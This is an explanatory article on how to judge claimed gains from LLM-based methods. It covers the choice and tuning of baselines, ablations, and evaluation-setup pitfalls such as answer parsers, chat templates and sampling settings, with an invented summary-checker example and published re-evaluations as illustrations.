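# Baseline comparisons in studies of LLM-based methods: when a claimed gain is established

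## What a claim of improvement says

In a baseline comparison, researchers run a new method and a baseline on the same problems and compare the scores. The baseline may be the strongest known rival, a standard technique that takes little compute, or no method at all. Most claims of progress in machine learning rest on such comparisons. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) examined papers accepted by major AI conferences between 2021 and 2025 and found that the share claiming state-of-the-art performance in their abstracts frequently exceeded 30%.

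### Models, datasets and scores

A language model predicts words from the words around them. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, does this with a neural network. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) explain in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that developers first train an LLM on a very large and general body of text, then usually on narrower material such as questions with their answers. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve.

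An LLM-based method is any procedure in which an LLM does part of the work. The simplest is a single prompt, a written instruction to which the model replies once. Researchers also ask a model the same question several times and keep the most common answer, give it documents to consult, or pass its replies to a second program. Some methods use several AI agents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public AI-testing bodies, defines an agent in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a system that pursues a goal on its own, calling tools such as a web browser in a loop. Many researchers use the word more loosely, for copies of a model that have separate instructions and read one another's messages.

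Researchers score a method on problems with known answers. A dataset is a collection of items, here usually inputs paired with the desired output, or label. A benchmark consists of one or more datasets and a way of scoring, and the metric is the rule that turns a method's outputs into a number. Stoltz and colleagues give the example of GLUE, an older benchmark that combines nine smaller ones. In one, the input is a film review, the desired output is "positive" or "negative", and the metric is accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. In another, the model rates how similar two sentences are, and the metric is the correlation between its ratings and people's. GLUE's final score is the average of the nine scores. Some authors write "evaluation" where others write "benchmark".

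Researchers also divide the items by purpose, because a method can fit the peculiarities of items already used to develop it. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the EU AI Act's legal definitions of the three divisions. Training data are for fitting a system's learnable parameters. Validation data are for evaluating the trained system and tuning the settings it does not learn. Testing data are for independently evaluating the system before it goes on the market.

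The boundaries between training, validation and test data blur easily with LLM-based methods. A prompt has no parameters to fit, but researchers often choose its wording by trying several versions and keeping the one that scores best. The items used to compare the versions are validation data, whatever they are called, and a score on them is no longer independent evidence. It also matters whether the test items come from the same dataset as the training items (a within-dataset split) or from another one (an across-dataset split).

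### An invented example

Suppose a tool checks summaries by flagging each sentence that the source document does not support. Three LLM agents discuss each sentence for two rounds, and then a small classifier, which the developers trained on labelled sentences, decides whether to flag it.

The paper reports that its tool gets 430 of 500 test sentences from one dataset right (86%), against 405 (81%) for one plain prompt. Always answering "supported" gets 300 right (60%). This is a trivial baseline, meaning a fixed rule that learns nothing from the inputs, and it gives a floor without which a reader could not tell whether 81% is a strong score or a poor one. The abstract's only line on these results is "our method beats existing methods."

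### The full claim behind the short one

A claim that one method is better than another is too vague to test. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a tutorial for engineering students, illustrates this with two ways of scheduling jobs on a computer. One runs them in order of arrival, and the other, SRPT, runs whichever has the least work left. "SRPT is better" is not a hypothesis, since no result could contradict it. "SRPT improves mean latency by 60%" includes a number, but a reader still cannot tell whether the gain is genuine or the product of one lucky simulation or an unrealistic rate of arriving jobs.

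Krishnamachari's fuller version reports 30 simulations, each with a different random seed, at each of four workloads. SRPT cut the mean total time jobs spent waiting and running by 63% at the lightest load and by 92% at the heaviest, and its advantage shrank when very long jobs were rarer. These details let a sceptic rerun the comparison and predict where the gain will be smaller.

For an LLM-based method, the full claim runs: method M scores higher than baseline B on task T, measured on data D, with resources R, by an amount that matters. In symbols,

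score(M; T, D, R) − score(B; T, D, R) ≥ δ

where δ is the smallest gain worth having. T, D and R appear on both sides of the minus sign, and the subtraction means little unless they are the same on both. Image processing has the same difficulty. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI*, writes that "state of the art" is a relation and not a property: a method holds the title with respect to a dataset, a split, a metric, a way of preparing the data, a resource limit and a date. If a paper omits the test procedure, the tuning or the resources, two comparisons can look identical and still be unequal.

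| Part of the claim | In the invented example | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Method M | Three agents, two rounds, a trained classifier | One component produces the whole gain |
| Baseline B | One plain prompt | A better prompt, or another method, closes the gap |
| Task T | Deciding whether the source supports a sentence | Accuracy is a poor measure of useful flagging |
| Data D | 500 sentences from one dataset | The gain disappears on other data |
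| Resources R | Six model replies per sentence and labelled training data, against one reply | The baseline catches up on an equal budget |
| Amount | Five percentage points | Chance produced the gap, or the gap is too small to pay for |

(The count of six replies assumes that each agent speaks once a round.) Any of these parts can be false while the others are true, and each later section tests one of them.

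The task and its metric need checking even when the rest of the claim is in order. The invented tool is meant to find unsupported sentences. If always answering "supported" is right 60% of the time, then 300 of the 500 sentences are supported and 200 are not, and the fixed answer finds none of the 200. The tool makes 70 errors, and accuracy counts them all alike. Suppose all 70 were unsupported sentences that the tool missed. It would then catch 130 of the 200, or 65%. Suppose instead that all 70 were false alarms. It would then catch every unsupported sentence, and 74% of its 270 flags would be right. Both versions score 86%, but an editor would find them very different to use. Krishnamachari recommends choosing one primary metric that fits the main claim before running anything, and keeping it once the results are in.

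The phrase "measured on data D" is also ambiguous. It can refer to a tool's score on 500 particular sentences or to the score it would get on all sentences of that sort. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary of a report by the US standards agency, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is what matters to someone who wants to use a summary checker on next month's summaries.

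The size of a gain means little without considering the resources used to achieve it. Krishnamachari gives the example of a method that improves the main metric by 3% but raises overhead tenfold, and so is not unambiguously better. Qiu writes that in image restoration, a fidelity gain of 0.1 decibels can be valuable if it recurs under a demanding controlled comparison, but immaterial if it came from unacknowledged extra data, computing power or tuning to the test. In the invented example, a gain of five points means 25 more correct verdicts in 500 and takes about six times as many model replies. That might be well worth it for a hospital that checks discharge letters, but not for a website that summarises sports reports.

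Some authors instead claim the same quality for less money. They also need to state a margin, meaning how far below the expensive method the cheaper one can score and still count as equal. Krishnamachari wants authors to set this margin before they see the data, because an experiment that finds no difference may only have been too small to detect one.

### Ablations, simple baselines and the best existing method

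A claim that a method is better can refer to several different comparisons. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, say that a new deep-learning method needs to be compared with reduced versions of itself, with something simpler, and with the best existing models. A method that succeeds in one of these comparisons still needs the others.

A new method usually combines several parts, so comparing the whole method with a baseline doesn't show which part produced the gain. To test whether one part helps, researchers run an ablation, in which they remove or change that part, rerun the experiments and measure the drop in performance. Abramovich and Chechik (2025), in *AblationBench*, collected 230 ablations from 83 published papers and found that 59% modified a component and 41% removed one. At least one reviewer mentioned ablations for nearly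 half of the papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, from 2023 to 2025.

For the invented tool, an ablation could let the three agents answer without reading one another's messages, or replace the classifier with a majority vote. If accuracy stayed at 86% without the discussion, the discussion would be adding nothing to accuracy on this dataset. But no ablation can show whether a far simpler program that nobody ran would match the whole tool, even if every part of the tool helps.

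Testing whether a method's complexity is needed requires a simple baseline, a standard method that takes little compute, such as one plain prompt or a linear classifier on word counts, which adds up a learned weight for each word. Ellington and colleagues took 36 prediction tasks from studies in Nature, Science, Cell and related journals, each of which had presented a deep-learning model. They had Claude Opus 5, an LLM from Anthropic, write a baseline for each task five times. Each script could run for at most 30 minutes, on ordinary processors and without any previously trained model. On 12 of the 36 tasks, the median of the five baselines matched or beat the published model.

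Those models were built for scientific data, so the proportion may not carry over to LLM-based methods. The task documentation also usually stated the score to reach, although the agent had no access to the test labels. Even so, the agent matched the published result on a third of the tasks with half an hour of computing, and peer review had not revealed that this was possible. The published model stayed ahead on the other 24 tasks, sometimes by a wide margin. Ellington and colleagues measure the gap with "simple baseline strength", the share of the published model's gain over a trivial baseline that the simple baseline recovers.

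A method can beat every simple baseline and still be no advance, because someone may already have published a better one. Only a comparison with the best existing method settles that, and phrases like "beats existing methods" and "state of the art" imply such a comparison. Oh lists what readers may take these phrases to mean: a better average score, a gain of meaningful size, consistent wins across tasks, and a ranking that survives small changes to the benchmark. Studies usually check only the average score. Stoltz and colleagues point out that authors typically pick the competitors, rerun the competitors' scores themselves, and choose which benchmarks to report. These choices give authors considerable freedom, even when they act in good faith.

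Qiu ranks kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest and matches each to the wording it can support. The weakest is a score alone, followed by a win over named baselines under matched conditions, evidence that the proposed idea caused the gain, a gain that holds under new conditions, and an improvement on the real problem. A leaderboard, the public ranking of methods on a benchmark, normally supports only claims at the first two levels.

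The invented study compares its tool with only one baseline, a plain prompt. The phrase "existing methods" therefore goes beyond the evidence, since the study tested no published checker of summaries. It also includes no ablation to separate the effects of the tool's several differences from the prompt: the tool makes more calls to the model, its agents read each other's messages, and its classifier had access to labelled sentences that the prompt lacked. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that on these 500 sentences the tool gave 25 more correct verdicts than the prompt did. The next question is whether this gain of five percentage points is real.

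## Choosing what to compare with

In the invented example, a tool for checking summaries beat one plain prompt by five percentage points. Its developers chose that prompt as the only baseline, and the gain could have been larger, smaller or negative against a different one.

### How researchers pick baselines

Many researchers copy their baseline scores from an earlier paper on the same problem, which takes less work than running every rival method again. Copying is harmless if the test conditions match and the researchers say what they copied. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of papers on a popular technique for adding artificial examples of a rare class to training data, describes a paper whose baseline results match an earlier paper's value for value on all nine datasets they have in common. The later paper's authors mention that they used the same datasets, but not that they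 copied the scores, so a reader would take the numbers for a second, independent measurement.

A baseline score can be well below what the method can achieve, whether authors copy the score or rerun the method. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used LLMs to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers on graph machine learning, which makes predictions from networks such as citation links or the bonds in a molecule. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method had a significantly lower score than another paper had already reported for it. In 38.5% of cases, using the better published score would have closed at least half the gap between the score in the paper's table and the best score known for any method. These percentages may be somewhat high, since the extraction can mix results from different test procedures. The rate was lower for a group of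 datasets whose maintainers keep a public leaderboard, which is consistent with many authors not knowing of the better score. Looking up the highest published score for each baseline takes a few minutes, and a large shortfall is a reason to check one's own run.

Researchers also choose baselines they can run. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026), a benchmark of how well LLMs plan experiments, includes a rule that baselines must have an official implementation or established community code. The rule is sensible because nobody can test a method fairly from a vague description. But it also excludes strong methods that lack such code, so the best baseline in a study may not be the best existing method. Commercial LLMs that their makers later withdraw cause a similar problem. Authors who leave out a method they can't run can still quote its published score and explain why they didn't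 run it.

Researchers can also choose weak baselines unintentionally. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, say this happens when researchers compare a new deep-learning method only with other deep-learning methods. If the earlier methods had beaten only weak baselines, beating them proves little, and each new winner becomes the next paper's baseline. According to *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), many papers written by AI agents also compare mainly with older or easier baselines. One agent's paper on data-cleaning pipelines closely resembled an existing method, ShapleyPipe, which the agent neither cited nor tested.

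The number of baselines also matters. Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026), in *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, reviewed 28 papers on feature selection, the choice of the most useful input columns before training a model. They calculated a win rate for each new method, the share of datasets on which it beat every baseline its authors had chosen. The average was 78%. Papers from before 2010 used 2.6 baselines on average and had a win rate of 100%, while papers from the 2020s used 7.7 baselines and had a win rate of 68.5%. The extra baselines explain part of the fall, because each added baseline makes it harder to beat them all. They may not be the only cause, since later papers also used more datasets and the field had matured.

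Only six of the 28 papers allowed a comparison with doing nothing, which in feature selection means keeping every column. In those six, the new methods beat the full set of columns on 74% of datasets on average. On the rest, selecting columns did not improve the score, although it may still have saved computing time.

### What stronger baselines did to earlier claims

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues note that, long before LLMs, a 2009 analysis of text search had concluded that a stream of published improvements did not add up to progress. They studied recommender systems, which pick a short list of items for each user of a shop or website. They gathered 18 deep-learning recommenders from four leading conferences held between 2015 and 2018, and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. They reran those seven on the original data with the settings that the inventors had reported.

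Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues compared seven neural recommenders with their original baselines and with some old, simple methods. One simple method recommends items that resemble those a user already chose, another recommends what similar users chose, and a third follows short random paths through the network of users and items. The researchers tried 35 settings for each simple method on each dataset. The simple methods often beat six of the seven neural recommenders. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear ranking method.

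On the Epinions dataset, a rule that recommends the most popular items to everybody put the right item among its top five 54% of the time. The neural method under test did so 42% of the time, and the best of the other simple methods 38%. Ratings in Epinions concentrate on a small number of items, which suits this rule. The original paper had not included the rule as a baseline. On another of that paper's datasets, the rule scored 18% and the neural method 81%, so the rule's strength had to be measured on each dataset.

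The 11 recommenders the team could not reproduce may have been better or worse than the seven it could. A longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), covered 12 reproducible neural methods, and simple methods could beat 11 of them.

The same thing happened in physics. Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as pressure or heat vary over space and time. Computers solve them approximately with numerical methods that specialists have refined for decades, and neural networks could do this faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every article that compared the speed of a machine-learning solver with that of a standard one on equations related to fluids. Of the 82 articles they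 found, 76 reported that machine learning did better. They judged that 60 of those 76 (79%) had used a weak baseline and that 14 had compared fairly.

Their first rule was to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver can run much faster if it settles for a coarser answer, so timing a very precise solver against an approximate network overstates the network's speed advantage. Their second rule was to compare with an efficient numerical method for the equation. Choosing one takes expertise, and a poor choice can be orders of magnitude slower. Three of the articles named a weaker baseline in the abstract and gave the result against a stronger one only in the results section or an appendix.

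McGreivy and Hakim also reran ten of the articles with better baselines. In seven, the stronger baseline beat the machine-learning solver. The solver kept its advantage in the other three, including the most cited article of all. In nine of the ten, the stronger baseline was at least a hundred times as fast as the article's original baseline. The ten are not a random sample, because McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited articles on simple geometries. Articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains, so a very large speed-up is itself a reason to check the baseline.

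Ellington and colleagues list more cases of this kind. Seven deep-learning models failed to beat simple baselines at predicting how cells respond to genetic changes. On nine forecasting datasets, one-layer linear models outperformed Transformers, the network design most LLMs use. In nearly all these cases, the new method was published without a comparison to an older method of a different type that needed less compute.

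### Five baselines and the claims that need them

A better way to choose baselines is to start from the paper's claim and identify other explanations that would produce the same score. Five baselines cover most of them.

| Baseline | Explanation it can rule out | Claim that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial baseline | Lopsided data or a lenient metric produces the score | "The method works" |
| Simple baseline | The task is easy enough for a cheap standard method | "The task needs an LLM" or "the extra complexity pays" |
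| The same LLM with a plain prompt | The model alone produces the score | "Our agents, retrieval or training improve the result" |
| Best existing method | Someone has already published something as good | "Beats existing methods" or "state of the art" |
| Current practice, often people | Users already do as well without the tool | "Ready to use" or "replaces human checkers" |

A trivial baseline takes almost no effort to run, so there is no good reason to omit it. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines for research on algorithms that choose or configure other algorithms, recommends always including a simple, well-known method and notes that random baselines are often relevant and very easy to run. The usual choice is the most common label for classification, the average for predicting quantities, and the most popular items for recommendation.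 If several trivial baselines are plausible, authors can run them all and report the best.

Researchers commonly use word counts or embeddings for a simple baseline on text. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A linear classifier can use these numbers in place of word counts. Suppose that in the invented example somebody trains a linear classifier on embeddings of each sentence and its source document, using the same labelled sentences as the tool's classifier. It gets 395 of the 500 test sentences right (79%), which is 19 points more than always answering "supported" and 2 points less than the plain prompt. Most of the tool's accuracy therefore doesn't require an LLM to reason, although the tool still makes 35 fewer errors than the linear classifier.

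Comparing a tool with a plain prompt to the same model shows whether the tool's design adds anything, which a comparison with the linear classifier cannot show. LLMs improve quickly, so a new tool built on this year's model will often beat a published method built on an older one even if the tool's design adds nothing. The comparison isolates the effect of the design only if both use the same version of the model and have the same access to the input. If the three agents see the whole source document and the plain prompt includes only an extract, the gain may come from the extra text.

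The best existing method can be hard to find and run. Authors have to search beyond the papers they already know, and the most useful candidates are those closest in design to the new method, since they could make it redundant. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* recommends comparing with both classic methods and leading ones from the last two or three years, drawn from different families of technique. When the best existing method uses an older LLM, authors can run it both as published and with the new method's LLM. Comparing with the published version shows the gain over what users have now, while using the same LLM in both methods shows whether the new design is better than the old one.

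A paper does not always need all five comparisons. A researcher who claims only that discussion among agents improves on a single reply needs to compare against the same LLM with a plain prompt, and can leave out human checkers. A company that tells hospitals its tool can replace a manual check most needs a comparison with human checkers, and hospitals won't much care whether the tool beats last year's academic prototype.

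### How close a simple baseline comes

A difference of seven points between a simple baseline and a new method is hard to judge alone. It would be large if the method were only ten points better than a trivial rule and small if it were 60 points better. Simple baseline strength, the measure that Ellington and colleagues use, takes this into account. As a formula:

simple baseline strength = (simple − trivial) / (new method − trivial)

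Each term is a score on the same test. The result is 0 if the simple baseline is no better than the trivial one, and 1, or 100%, if it matches the new method. The formula also works for error measures, where lower is better, because the top and the bottom change sign together. For the linear classifier in the invented example,

(79 − 60) / (86 − 60) = 19 / 26 ≈ 73%.

So a cheap classifier recovers almost three quarters of the tool's gain over always answering "supported". The plain prompt recovers 21/26, or 81%.

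The ratio depends on which trivial rule is used. Against a coin flip, which would get about 50% right, the linear classifier would recover 29/36, or 81%, while classifying the same number of sentences correctly. Authors therefore need to state the trivial score next to the ratio. The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in score when the method barely beats the trivial rule. In one of the 36 tasks that Ellington and colleagues studied, predicting how chemicals change the activity of genes, the trivial rule already reached a correlation of 0.862 and the published model 0.973. A gain of 0.01 on that task raises the ratio by about nine percentage points. In another task, where the trivial rule scored 0 and the published model 0.92, the same gain raises it by about one point.

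The 36 tasks came from open-access articles published between January 2024 and September 2026. They cover eight scientific fields, with at least three tasks in each, and all use public data. Claude Opus 5 worked without network access and could run only one script per attempt. The instructions asked for "a reasonable baseline model", and the team relied on the limits on time and hardware to keep the models simple. Of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, and 47 used a neural-network library. "Simple" here therefore means standard and needing little computation, and it includes nonlinear models.

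The median simple baseline strength was 95.5% and the mean 85.7%, so on the typical task the script recovered nearly all of the published model's gain over a trivial rule. The 12 tasks on which the scripts matched or beat the published model are the extreme cases of a broad pattern.

On six tasks, the strength was below 50%. One was predicting the energies of a fatty-acid molecule, where the trivial rule had an error of 7.74 and the published network had an error of 0.11. In all six, the agent had to work from raw sequences, written-out structures or atomic coordinates, without a ready-made table of features. This can't fully explain the low strengths, because several tasks with the same kinds of input came out near 100%. Failed scripts also make the results harder to interpret. Of 180 attempts, 23 crashed before producing predictions, and each of the six weak tasks had at least one crash.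 Counting the crashes as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged. Even so, the complexity of the deep-learning models was probably justified on these six tasks, as far as a half-hour script can test that.

The task documentation stated the score to beat for at least 23 of the 36 tasks, which is the most obvious objection to the study. However, each attempt had only one run, so the agent could not keep adjusting its script until it reached that score. Ellington and colleagues also ran a separate experiment on nine tasks in which the agent worked without this documentation. The median strength was 88% with the full text of the paper (its reported scores masked), 82% with no paper text, 62% with a tenth of the training data, and 17% with no training data. The agent was evidently learning from the data and not just remembering the papers, although its own training may have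 included some of the datasets.

Of the four tasks in both experiments, three had about the same scores. The score on the fourth, predicting finger forces from nerve recordings, dropped from 101% to 15%. The missing documentation had included an instruction to fit a separate model for each person and direction of movement. One setup detail can therefore decide whether a simple baseline scores very well or very badly, and a reader who sees only a low score in a table can't tell whether the method is weak or was set up badly.

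The comparison by Ellington and colleagues has other limits. They used the scores reported in the articles and did not rerun the published models, which may have had far more computing time than the scripts. For 13 tasks, the published score also summarises several splits of the data, while the script ran on one. A published model may also have contributed an explanation or a scientific insight even if a script matches its accuracy. These limits do not excuse leaving out a simple baseline, because an author can now get one from an LLM in an afternoon, and so can a reviewer when the data are public.

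### Sparse autoencoder probes against logistic regression

Published studies sometimes disagree about whether a method beats simple baselines, in large part because they use different baselines. A well-documented case comes from research on the inner workings of LLMs. An LLM represents each token (a word or piece of a word) it reads as a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect something about the text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that converts the activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers hope each nonzero entry corresponds to one recognisable concept.

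If that were so, a probe that used SAE entries should have an advantage, particularly when examples are scarce or unreliable. In 2024 Bricken and colleagues reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed their baselines on one dataset. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. Their main baseline was logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, trained directly on the activations. They also tried four other ordinary methods and tuned each with ten settings.

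They tested whether someone who already has other methods would gain by adding SAE probes. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, yet the average test score dropped slightly when SAE probes were available. Adding SAE probes did not help when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced either. Where the researchers flipped some training labels at random, or changed the test texts by translating them or altering names, they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe was no better on average and often worse.

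Kantamneni and colleagues then tried to explain the earlier positive result. Their own probes had read only the activations at the last token of each text, whereas Bricken and colleagues had taken the largest value of each SAE entry across all tokens, which gives the probe information from the whole text. Bricken and colleagues had treated the baseline in the same way. This looked fair but put the baseline at a disadvantage, because taking the maximum works poorly on raw activations.

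Kantamneni and colleagues measured the effect by repeating the comparison on 60 datasets. SAE probes that read only the last token had won 2.2% of the time. When the SAE probes could read every token and the baseline still read only the last one, the SAE probes won 19.6% of the time. The researchers then added a stronger baseline, a probe that learns which tokens to pay attention to, and the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent wins had occurred because the original baseline read only the last token. Another positive study, by Gallifant and colleagues, had also compared SAE probes that read many tokens with baselines that read one.

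SAEs did have one clear success, on a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE entry repeatedly conflicted with the official labels, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. Logistic regression could also find such errors, but on the mislabelled sentences, a classifier using only this entry matched the corrected labels considerably more often than logistic regression did.

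Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and concluded that the positive and negative results need not contradict each other. The studies differ in how they combine tokens, which SAE entries they keep, which classifier they train and which baseline they use. Positive and negative studies both examined probes that read many tokens, so reading many tokens cannot by itself explain the disagreement. The drop from 19.6% to 8.7% happened within one study and establishes that the baseline matters. Explaining the rest of the disagreement would take an experiment that fixes the model, data, labels and amount of tuning and varies one other thing at a time.

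Their advice on where to start depends on the purpose. To predict something known in advance, researchers should start with a well-tuned ordinary probe that has the same number of labels. To change what a model does, they should first try adjusting its activations directly. On a test of making an LLM answer in a chosen language, a direct adjustment scored 84.5 and one that used an SAE scored 42.3, but the two worked on different layers, so the gap may not be due to the SAE alone. SAEs look more promising for exploration, where researchers want a reusable list of concepts and do not yet know what they are looking for. A classifier trained on a fixed target is a poor baseline for that purpose because it can find only what its labels describe.

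### When the baseline is people

The invented tool would do work that an editor now does by checking each summary against its source. To show that the tool could take over, a study needs to score editors on the same sentences, and their score depends heavily on who they are, how long they have and what they can look up. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological knowledge, lists what a report should contain when it includes a human baseline: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, how much time they had, how they scored, and any important differences between their test and the model's. A report without a human baseline should give the reason, such as cost, legal constraints or safety risks, or explain why the comparison would not be informative.

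The choice of human baseline matters for ordinary tools too. A summary checker would look good against students given one minute per sentence, and might look bad against professional fact-checkers given an hour. Neither group is the right baseline if the organisation employs busy copy editors. The people should also be given the same task as the tool. If the tool reads the full source document, an editor who gets only the summary has to guess.

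Human scores are also hard to interpret because people usually supply the correct answers. For the grammar dataset with so many wrong labels, Kantamneni and colleagues cite an earlier check in which native speakers disagreed with the official labels on 13% of sentences. A person who judged every sentence as those speakers did would score 87%. A model that scored 90% would not necessarily know English better, since it may have learned the labelers' habits. Testers can reduce this problem by having several qualified people settle the answers first and using different people for the baseline.

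Current practice may be a person working alone, but some organisations already use a keyword filter or an older program, and others don't check summaries at all. Many tools are meant to assist people, and for these the relevant comparison is between editors with and without the tool. A high score for the tool alone doesn't show whether it helps editors. Stoltz and colleagues mention studies of AI in radiology in which the time saved was a few seconds or nothing. An editor who rereads every sentence that the summary checker flags, and then the rest to be safe, might not save any time either.

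## Making the baseline work as well as it can

In the invented example, the plain prompt got 81% of the 500 sentences right and the summary checker got 86%, a gap of 25 sentences. Suppose a colleague now reads the raw replies to the plain prompt. The parser, the small program that picks the verdict out of each reply, accepts only the words "supported" and "unsupported", so a reply such as "Yes, the document confirms this" was counted as an error. The colleague repairs the parser and adds a few worked examples from the labelled training sentences to the prompt. The plain prompt now gets 420 sentences right (84%), which reduces the summary checker's lead to 10 sentences.

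Repairing the parser doesn't help the tool, because its trained classifier always outputs one of two labels. The worked examples might help the tool, so a fair comparison also requires testing them in the agents' prompts. Suppose the colleague does this and the tool stays at 86%. The plain prompt then recovers 24/26, or 92%, of the tool's gain over always answering "supported", up from 81%. The plain prompt was a sensible baseline, but it was badly set up at first.

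### Prompts, parsers and settings

Many of these losses come from the evaluation setup, which is everything outside the model that affects its score, including the prompt, examples, sampling settings, parser and software.

The prompt's format can matter more than its wording. Developers often release an LLM as both a base model, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned model, trained further on questions and answers in a chat template. The template is a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. Using it with a base model, which was not trained on it, can badly lower the model's score.

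Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, measured the effect of the chat template on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. With greedy decoding, where the model takes the most likely next token at each step, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 72.2% right without the template and 50.6% with it. The instruction-tuned version scored 83.6% without it and 82.2% with it. But Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that instruction-tuned models consistently lost accuracy without a template. A reader can suspect the prompt format when a paper uses the same one for every model, or when an untrained model scores far below what other papers report for it on the same questions.

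A faulty parser is hard to notice because the score looks normal. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists how often a pattern-matching parser found no answer in the replies of different models. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the parser found no answer in 25.2% of replies from the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3 model and 3.6% of replies from the largest Gemma-3 model. Some of the difference between the two models' scores would therefore come from the parser.

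The bias is worst when a new method changes where the model writes its answer. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) studied four pairs of released models, each a seven-billion-parameter base model and a version trained further on mathematics. Both models answered multiple-choice questions on other subjects. Across six pairs, including these four, 58.3% of the further-trained models' readable answers came with a typeset box, the usual format in mathematics training, compared with 26.6% for the base models. The contrast was slightly stronger in the four pairs alone. The base models mostly stated their answers in a sentence such as "The correct answer is B".

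Lyu then scored the same stored replies twice, once with parsers from public code and once with a single parser that reads an answer in either place. The average gain from the further training was 22.5 points with the public parsers and 4.0 with the single parser. Pooling the comparisons, Lyu found that 82% of the reported gain came from the format of the answers. The share was 77% when LLMs replaced the single parser. On 500 science questions answered by one pair, the gain was 30.6 points with two public parsers that read only the box and 1.0 with a third that also looks for letters in the text.

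Lyu chose the prompts and applied some of the parsers to tests their makers had not used them on, so the 82% is not an estimate for published results. It also does not hold for every model. In one pair of larger, 32-billion-parameter models, format accounted for about 2% of the gain. There the base model already boxed nearly every answer when prompted to.

Parser problems show up in the extraction rate, the share of replies in which the parser finds any answer. This rate needs to be high and similar for both methods. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of LLMs reading and writing compressed language, withholds any claim that compression raised accuracy if the parser read fewer than 95% of the uncompressed replies. Of the study's 80 combinations of model, dataset and condition, 45 fell below that threshold. In one, the parser read under 4% of the uncompressed replies, which produced an apparent gain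 of five points from compression. Few papers report extraction rates, but anyone with the raw replies can compute them in minutes.

Sampling settings control how an LLM picks each token. The temperature sets how often it departs from the likeliest token, and top-p restricts the choice to the likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models on three sets of mathematics problems, varying one setting at a time. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved a model's score by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved it by up to 8. Two of the sets have only 30 and 40 problems, so random variation contributes to the largest swings. Because the best values differ from model to model, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the settings separately for each model and then keeping them fixed across tasks. A paper may have understated its baseline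 if it doesn't report the baseline's settings or runs the baseline with the values that suit the new method.

If a reply reaches the token limit before the model states its answer, the parser finds nothing and the reply counts as wrong. The papers that Hochlehnert and colleagues re-examined set limits between 3,000 and 32,768 tokens, and lowering the limit reduced accuracy by amounts that varied with the model and the problems. Giving both methods the same limit can still be unfair if the baseline reasons at greater length than the new method. Lyu could not score one small base model because almost all its replies ran to the limit. A large share of replies ending exactly at the limit is a sign that the limit is affecting the score.

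*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which tests how reliably 18 models answer, is a good template for reporting failures. It sorts its 5,823 failed attempts into wrong answers (95%), refusals (3%), replies cut off by the token limit (2%) and technical errors (0.1%). A breakdown like this for each method would let readers see whether a baseline got the task wrong or didn't deliver an answer.

### Tuning trials and software bugs

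Authors usually spend weeks adjusting their own method and run the baseline once with its default settings. Some of the method's advantage may then come from the extra tuning. Chance also inflates its best score more, because the highest of a hundred noisy scores tends to be higher than the highest of ten.

Min-p is a rule for picking tokens that discards any token much less likely than the most likely one. The paper that introduced it reported that it produced better and more varied text than older rules such as top-p. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) found that in one of that paper's experiments, min-p had received about twice as many tuning trials as top-p and about ten times as many as basic sampling, which adjusts only the temperature. It also found that, where two scores were available in that experiment, the original paper had reported the higher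 one for min-p and the lower one for top-p.

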